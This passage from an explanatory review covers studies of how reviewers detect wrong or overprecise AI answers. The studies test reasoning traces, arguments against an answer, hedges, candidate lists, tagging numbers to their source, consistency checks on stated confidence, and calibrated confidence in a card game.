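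Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but their figures don't support this for traces. The false trust rate was highest among people who saw only the answer. People who saw a trace accepted wrong answers no more often than that group did, and they accepted more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was about 60%, the same as for people who saw both sides. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about 4 percentage points, and it raised acceptance of right ones by more.

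In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72% for both sides and 57% for the actual trace. These ratings were a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most answers with traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so a confusing trace may be a useful warning.

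A case against an answer gives the reviewer particular steps to check. In the paper's example, the AI has evaluated an integral correctly, and the case against lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. But a model could write a similar list about almost any answer, and the list might make people doubt an answer they had good reason to be sure of. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone and 62% when they saw both sides, though this group was probably small.

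Participants judged only whether an answer was right, so the experiment doesn't test whether any format exposes false precision. An argument against "3,172 electric-car households" could be very useful if it included the point that a survey of 400 can't support the last digits. It could also omit that point and contain only objections to the arithmetic, which is correct.

### Choosing when to argue against an answer

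*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found separate evidence that arguments against an answer can help, at least when people already trust the AI. A simulated AI advised laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, learned the right answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI.

Srinivasan and Thomason found that when doctors' trust in the AI was high, they switched to 26% of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. Having the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was low and against it when trust was high cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause also made them less likely to accept wrong advice, but it didn't stop them from rejecting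 good advice.

The method requires an estimate of how much the person trusts the AI at each moment. The researchers asked people directly and couldn't predict it accurately from behavior alone. Their participants also learned from feedback that most reviewers never get.

Explanations can use ranges too. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI. Some saw which ranges of values for features such as floor area would have changed the AI's prediction. This group estimated prices more accurately than people who saw no explanation, and later let the AI decide more often. But they were no better at guessing what the AI would predict for other houses, and the experiment didn't test whether they could spot the AI's errors.

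### Hedges that send people to check

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" can help people catch errors if it leads them to check other sources, even though it gives them no argument to assess. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions.

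In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The table shows how often participants' own final answers were correct.

| What participants saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
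|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Overall accuracy was significantly higher among people who saw first-person hedges (72.8%) than among people whose AI never hedged (63.9%), even though the hedges were uninformative. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 points when the AI was wrong. Impersonal hedges had a smaller, non-significant effect on overall accuracy. The breakdown in the table is exploratory.

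Hedges helped partly because people checked hedged answers more. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge would help much less if the reviewer had no other source to check.

People still agreed with 48% of the wrong answers that included a first-person hedge. Participants without AI scored slightly higher overall (74.2%) than any group that had it, though the AI was wrong half the time, which made this a hard test of AI assistance.

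The hedge that prevented the most mistakes also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 when the AI never hedged. Gaertig and Simmons likewise found that "I am not sure, but I think" lowered people's ratings of human advisers. A developer who chose wording by popularity might therefore remove the most effective hedge.

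Hedges can't help reviewers catch wrong answers that a model gives without hedging. The models tested in *Wrong with Confidence* gave three-quarters of their wrong answers this way.

### Listing several answers, or giving a vaguer one

A list of candidate answers shows both how unsure a model is and what else might be true. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, describe a way to make such lists contain a right answer at a chosen rate. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer for reliability, and the list keeps every answer above a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the developer uses past questions with known answers and picks the strictest one that satisfies this condition:

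(past questions whose list has no right answer + 1) ÷ (past questions + 1) ≤ allowed miss rate

With 99 past questions and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the lists may fail on at most nine of them. The reasoning is similar to that behind conformal adjustment of ranges, and it also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones.

The guarantee is more limited for lists than for ranges, because a range can always be widened until it includes the truth, while a list can contain only answers the model has produced. Suppose that none of the model's attempts was right for 15 of the 99 past questions. Even a list of every attempt would fail on those 15, so no cut-off could bring the miss rate down to 10%. Li and colleagues calculate the lowest achievable miss rate first, so a developer knows which targets are impossible.

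A short list suggests to a reviewer that the model is confident, while a long one is a reason to check. But the reliability score rises when the model's attempts agree, so if the model makes the same mistake every time, the list may contain only that mistake. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which lists with guaranteed coverage improved people's decisions. Their own experiments, with five models and six sets of questions, examined the lists' coverage and length.

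A model can also use repeated attempts at the same question to decide how much detail to give, as in Ellinger and Groh's example of Einstein's birth date. This removes false precision before the answer reaches the reviewer.

It doesn't make the remaining errors easier to see. If every attempt gave the wrong year, "1878" would look just as reliable as the correct "1879". A vaguer answer can even remove a clue. A reviewer who sees "3,172" may wonder how anyone counted so exactly and ask about the survey, but would have no such reason to ask if the answer were "about 3,000".

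### Matching a number to its source

Some wrong numbers are simple copying errors. A model might look up economic growth in the Philippines, find 5.7%, and report 6%. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025), who works at the World Bank, proposes catching these errors automatically:

1. The database returns each figure with an identification code.
2. The model writes its answer and tags each figure with the matching code.
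3. A separate program compares each tagged number with the database.
4. The screen shows a mark beside numbers that match and a warning beside those that don't. Untagged numbers get no mark.

The display software adds the mark, so the model can't fake it by writing a tick in its answer. Developers can require an exact match, permit rounding, or accept a nearby number if it is preceded by "about".

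The strictest setting can favor false precision. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave Philippine growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model rounded this to 5.69%, and the program attached a warning because the two figures weren't identical. The program would have accepted all 14 decimal places, although economic growth can't be measured that precisely. A rule that permits rounding avoids this problem.

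A match also shows only that a number agrees with the source. A wrong figure would pass if the database contained it. A correct 2024 figure would also pass in a sentence about 2023, because the program compares only the number. The program doesn't yet cover numbers that the model calculates, so the figure of 3,172 electric-car households would get no mark. But if the town had already stored 3,172 in its database as an estimate, it would pass, with no sign that it came from a survey of 400 households.

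Solatorio proves that the program marks numbers as designed, but leaves how users react to the marks for future work. One risk Solatorio raises is that users will take a mark as approval of the whole answer.

### Checks that need no known answer

A reviewer can also ask a model for its confidence in several ways and look for contradictions. One way is to request ranges at different confidence levels, preferably in separate conversations. For the electric-car question, the survey supports these ranges:

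- 50% confidence: about 2,960 to 3,390
- 90% confidence: about 2,650 to 3,700
- 99% confidence: about 2,360 to 3,990

Suppose a model is asked for ranges with a 50%, a 90% and a 99% chance of containing the true number, and it answers "3,000 to 3,350" all three times. One range can't have three different chances of being right, so at least two of the three claims are wrong, whatever the true number is. GPT-4o-mini might well have failed this check in FermiEval, where its ranges contained the true answer about as often whatever level of confidence was requested.

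A reviewer can find subtler problems by comparing the widths of the ranges. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 90% range should be about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range, and a 99% range about 1.6 times as wide as a 90% range. Much smaller increases are a reason to doubt the ranges. But ranges can pass this check and still all be too narrow or centered on the wrong number.

Another check is to add up a model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* with six open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used multiple-choice questions with four options and asked about each option separately. Only one option could be right, so the four confidence figures should have added up to 100%.

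The model's confidence in the options added up to far more than 100%. When the researchers presented each option as the model's own earlier answer, the total averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on how they measured confidence. When they presented the same option as coming from the user, the total averaged between about 135% and 243%.

These totals measure overconfidence without an answer key. One option in four is right, so confidence should average 25% across the options. A total of 198% means an average of about 50%, which is about 25 points too high, and a total of 315% means an average of about 79%, which is about 54 points too high. These averages include options the model would never have chosen, so they don't measure how overconfident it is in the answers it gives.

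How confidence is measured also matters. In one version, the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. "Medium" became 50%, so a model that rated its confidence as medium for all four options would have totaled 200%. Those ratings are inconsistent as probabilities, but they don't sound overconfident.

The results suggest a simple precaution of showing the model its answer as if the user had written it and asking how likely the answer is to be correct. This lowered confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points on average across the three measures and improved calibration. GPT-5.2, which is not open-weight, showed the same pattern, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

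For the electric-car question, a reviewer could ask in three separate questions how likely the number is to be below 2,650, between 2,650 and 3,700, and above 3,700. If the answers added up to well over 100%, at least one would have to be too high. Adding up to exactly 100% wouldn't show that the figures were accurate, since a model could give 98% to the wrong range and 1% to each of the others.

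### Exact numbers with a separate statement of doubt

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis argues that the common practice of rounding an estimate to show doubt throws away information. Suppose someone thinks there is a 12% chance of a famine in South Sudan this year but says "10%" to avoid sounding too sure. Listeners can't tell whether this means exactly 10% or somewhere near it, and anyone who uses it in a further calculation starts with a figure that is a sixth too low.

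Lewis would keep the 12% and add how firmly he holds it, which he calls its resilience. He might say that he expects five more hours of work to change his estimate by about 6 percentage points. For a quantity such as a person's height, he might add a range or a standard error. Giving an expected change is similar, but it also works for probabilities, where the "true" value may never become known.

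Forecasting research gives this some support. In the studies Lewis summarizes, rounding probabilities to seven levels made even mediocre forecasters significantly less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points significantly reduced accuracy only for superforecasters, the people with the best records, and rounding to the nearest 5 had no detectable effect on them. Lewis argues that the other forecasters probably lost some accuracy too, but too little for the studies to detect.

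Rounding probabilities causes only small losses by the usual measure, expected squared error. If a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated, rounding p to q raises this error by (p − q)². Rounding 12% to 10% therefore adds 0.0004 to an expected error of about 0.106, an increase of less than half a percent. Lewis estimates the loss from using seven levels at around one percent for typical forecasters. This measure can still understate the practical harm. Rounding a 4% risk to zero adds only 0.0016 to the expected error, but it could lead someone to take no precautions.

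The same reasoning can be used to decide how many digits to keep in the electric-car estimate, which has a standard error of about 317 households. Rounding such estimates to the nearest hundred raises the average squared error by less than 1%, while rounding to the nearest thousand raises it by about 83%. So "about 3,200, give or take 300" keeps nearly all the useful information in "3,172, give or take 300". Lewis's argument is a good reason not to round to "about 3,000", but it gives little reason to keep the last two digits.

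The usefulness of giving an exact figure with a range also depends on users paying attention to both. People tend to read exact digits as a sign of confidence, and they can overlook how wide a range is. If a user remembers "3,172" but forgets the range, the extra digits make the answer seem more certain than it is.

A statement of resilience gives reviewers one more thing they can test without knowing the true answer. If a model predicts that further work would change its estimate by about 300, the reviewer can have it do the work and compare the actual change with the prediction. A model that repeatedly predicts small changes and then makes large ones is overprecise. The test would miss any mistake that the extra work doesn't correct, such as misreading the survey the same way every time.

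### When calibrated confidence still misleads

An AI's confidence can fail to help a reviewer even when it is perfectly calibrated, because the reviewer has to combine it with their own. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this in an online card game with 703 people. In each round, the computer drew a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the drawn card's color and gave their confidence. They then saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red and could change their guess.

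Suppose two piles of cards are the same size, one 75% red and the other 45% red, and the AI gives a 60% chance of drawing a red card from each. Its confidence is calibrated, because 60% of the cards across both piles are red. Someone who sees a fair sample from each pile can add information the AI lacks by being more confident of red for the first pile than for the second.

For one group, the researchers reversed this advantage by rigging the samples. These players' samples tended to contain too many red cards when the pile had fewer reds than the AI's figure implied, and too few when it had more. In the example, they would feel surer of red with the mostly black pile. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this a lack of alignment between the AI's confidence and the user's. A sensible player leans toward red when both the AI and their own impression favor it, so they will lean toward red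 on the wrong piles.

When their first guess was the worse bet, players in the better-aligned groups ended up with the better guess after seeing the AI's figure at least 15 percentage points more often than players with rigged samples. The AI was equally well calibrated for all of them.

Some of that gap may have come from the rigged samples, which gave players worse evidence as well as less alignment. Another group allows a cleaner comparison. Its samples were rigged in the same way, but the researchers adjusted the AI's figures to account for how earlier players' confidence had related to the true colors. The adjustment improved final guesses by only about 2 points, and the evidence for this improvement was strong only for players whose first guess had already been the better one.

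A reviewer's confidence could also be misaligned for ordinary reasons. For example, someone who lives on a street full of electric cars may be most confident in an AI's estimate of how common such cars are when the estimate is too high. The adjustment in the card game relied on 302 other players' confidence ratings and on knowing what was in the piles, so it can't be used for questions whose answers nobody ever learns.
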